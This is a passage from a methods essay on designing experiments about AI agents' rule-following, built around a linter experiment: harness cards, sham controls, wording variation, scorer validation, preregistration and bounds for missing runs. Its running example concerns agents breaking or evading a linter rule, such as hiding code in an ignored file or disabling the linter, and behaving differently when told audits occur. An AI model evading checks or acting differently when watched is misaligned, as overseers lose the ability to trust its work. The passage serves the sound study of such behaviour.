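Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons that run every model in the same harness and comparisons that vary the harness as a factor. Using one harness takes less engineering, but the resulting ranking may not hold in other harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness called SEAL, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SEAL.

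Using the same harness for every model may still be a tolerable compromise. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested models in seven harnesses. Choosing a separate harness for each model raised the share of new tasks completed in full by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using one harness for all. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76), so a shared harness is riskiest when some of the models are weak. These results concern task success, and rule-breaking could depend on the harness more or less than success does.

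Varying the harness is worth the extra engineering when the claim is about models. Splitting the same number of runs between two harnesses leaves the estimate of the average difference between models about as precise as before, and also shows whether that difference depends on the harness. Both harnesses must let the model decide whether to obey the linter.

Whichever approach researchers choose, Zhang and colleagues want them to publish a *harness card*, which describes the harness in seven layers. The right-hand column of the table shows how each layer applies to the linter experiment.

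| Layer | What the card records | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | A tight limit may end a run before the agent can fix a violation |
| Tool | Tool list, descriptions, error format | A poor description may leave the linter unused |
| Context | Length cap, summarising, retrieval, memory | The harness may drop the linter's warning |
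| Scheduling | Rules for stopping, retrying and rolling back | A rollback may erase a violation |
| Observability | Logs, traces, checkpoints | The scorer needs every call to the linter |
| Verification | Self-checks, tests, final validation | The harness may catch the violation first |
| Governance | Permissions, blocked commands, human approval | The agent may be unable to disable the linter |

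The card's minimum fields omit the text of the system prompt. This is a serious gap in a study of traits, because one sentence in the prompt can change how an agent behaves. Researchers should therefore attach the full text.

### Controls, wording, timing and scoring

**Negative controls.** If adding a sentence about audits reduces violations, the cause might be the mention of audits or just the extra sentence about the code. A negative control resembles the treatment but lacks the part thought to cause the effect. Koley and Thiruvengadam ask for negative controls only in the assay on proxy goals, where the agent also runs without tools or without pressure.

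Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used a sham plan as a control. They gave customer-service agents either a written plan for the task or a sham plan with the same label and word count, made of shuffled words from the company's policy. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 points over the sham (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The sham made no clear difference compared with no plan. But shuffled words are also hard to read, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the plan's advice from the effect of readable text.

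A readable sham would be better for the linter experiment. If agents in the treatment condition read that inspectors audit 80% of changes, agents in the control condition could read that 80% of these repositories use the same licence. These two sentences can be the two levels of the audit factor. Runs that end before the agent edits anything should stay in their assigned condition. Zhang, Xu and Chen did this with runs that ended before the agent received its plan.

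**Wording.** The researcher should write perhaps ten equivalent versions of each instruction before the first run and assign them at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. The report should include the results for every version.

Repeating a quarter of the runs a month later would add 600 runs and bring the total cost to about $720. Koley and Thiruvengadam propose measuring stability by retesting. With only three models, getting the same ranking both times is weak evidence of stability, because two random rankings would match one time in six. The change in each model's violation rate is more informative, and its standard error here would be about 3 points.

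**Scoring.** A linter can find overlong functions, but a person or an LLM must also judge whether an agent evaded the rule, for instance by moving code to a file the linter ignores. If an LLM does this, people should check its judgments by labeling a sample of runs from each model in each new setting, without knowing which model produced them. In the experiments by Zhang, Xu and Chen, an LLM verifier wrongly rejected 16 of 92 correct results on retail tasks (17%) and 7 of 17 on airline tasks (41%), although 17 results are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

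**Withdrawing the claim.** The plan should also specify which results would require withdrawing the claim. For "model A is more obedient than model B", a reasonable policy is to withdraw the claim unless A breaks the rule less often in both harnesses, the 95% interval for the average difference excludes zero, and the later repeat finds a difference in the same direction. Withdrawing the claim would not show that the models are equally obedient.

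### Should researchers register the plan in advance?

These rules do little good if researchers can change them after seeing the results. In the ICML paper *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers should publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they collect data. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

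Vaccaro thinks the danger is greater with agents, because each further attempt costs pennies and there are thousands of defensible ways to set up an experiment. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro tested LLMs for anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen earlier. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, several prompts and questions, and two rules for handling outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented the result as robust.

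Some of that range is probably due to chance, and some reflects real differences between models and questions, so arbitrary choices matter less than the full range suggests. But a reader who sees the result for only one combination can't tell where in the range it falls.

In Vaccaro's template, the researcher lists the exact model versions, the full prompts, the rules for retries, exclusions and scoring, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The researcher may change the plan in response to early results if the registration specifies how. In the linter experiment, the researcher might register a plan to switch to harder tasks if the agent breaks the rule in fewer than 5% of pilot runs.

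Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a pleasing result. A sceptic can rerun a cheap experiment with new wordings and tasks, which is better evidence than a registration. But reviewers rarely have time to do this, and published code shows only the version that worked.

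Researchers can finish an experiment in an afternoon and register it the next morning. Vaccaro asks them to attest that data collection has not begun, but concedes that dishonest researchers can lie. As a safeguard, researchers could register a large pool of tasks and wordings, then select from it using a random number that someone else publishes later. They could still try out the pool before registering it, but they could not know which selection would be used.

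Researchers can still report unplanned discoveries as exploratory and test them again, so compulsory registration need not discourage them in the way some fear. More importantly, registration cannot make up for using only one harness.

### When cells are missing or an assumption is doubtful

Even a well-planned experiment can end up with missing runs. Zhang, Xu and Chen's main planning experiment was missing 213 of its 1,440 planned runs. Missing runs don't bias the results if they are a random sample of the planned runs, but agents that time out may well differ from those that finish.

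When the data do not determine a single number, a researcher can report the range of values they allow. For example, the comparison of real and sham plans had 276 possible pairs of runs, of which 265 were complete. The real plan did better in 19 more pairs than the sham did. The effect would be 2.9 percentage points (8/276) if all 11 missing pairs had favoured the sham, and 10.9 points (30/276) if all had favoured the real plan. So the missing pairs could not have reversed the result in this sample, although the range does not include sampling error.

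A missing combination of model and harness does more damage. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal harness and 2.0 in the improved one. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of tasks in the full harness. If nobody had run GLM-5.1 there, its score could have been anything from 0% to 100%, so GPT-5.4's average lead across the three harnesses could have been anywhere from −10.7 to 22.7 points.

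That range is too wide to be useful, but a *sensitivity analysis* can show how the answer depends on an assumption. GPT-5.4's lead averaged 2.25 points in the two observed harnesses. If its lead in the third differs from this by at most M points, then

average lead = 2.25 ± M/3

With M = 3, GPT-5.4's average lead is between 1.25 and 3.25 points. GLM-5.1 could be ahead on average only if M exceeds 6.75, and readers can judge whether so large an interaction is plausible. In the real grid, GLM-5.1 won by 2 points in the full harness, which corresponds to M = 4.25, and GPT-5.4 led by 0.8 points on average.

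The same approach works for an imperfect scorer. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that limits on the scorer's error rates imply limits on the true rate. If a judge flags a share r of all runs, detects a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share q of clean runs, the true violation rate is (r − q) / (s − q). Suppose the judge flags 18% of runs, and human labels show only that s is between 80% and 95% and q is between 0% and 2%. The true rate is then between 17.2% and 22.5%.

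Additional measurements can narrow such ranges. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) used an LLM's imperfect measurements to help bound an average when outcomes were missing for reasons related to their values. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, this narrowed the range by about 89%. An LLM's reading of an interrupted trace might also help bound how many unfinished runs would have broken the rule, but its guesses would not count as observed outcomes.

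### Matching the design to the claim

Some studies need fewer than 2,400 runs and only one harness. The table gives the minimum design for each of six claims about the linter experiment, from a report of one run to a claim about a model's trait.

| Claim | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| This system broke the rule here | One run with a complete log, the model's version and a harness card |
| This system breaks the rule in about 20% of runs on these tasks | Repeated, isolated runs of one fixed system; a validated scorer; an interval that accounts for shared tasks |
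| Mentioning audits makes this system more obedient | Random assignment to the audit sentence or a matched sham, with several wordings of each |
| Model A is more obedient than model B in this harness | Both models in that harness, with the same tasks and wordings; a scorer validated for each model |
| Model A is more obedient than model B across these harnesses | Both models in at least two harnesses that leave the choice to the model; results for each harness as well as the average; bounds for any missing cell |
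| Obedience is a trait of model A | Several models crossed with several harnesses and kinds of task; a later repeat; evidence that the score predicts obedience to other rules; a result, stated in advance, that would withdraw the claim |
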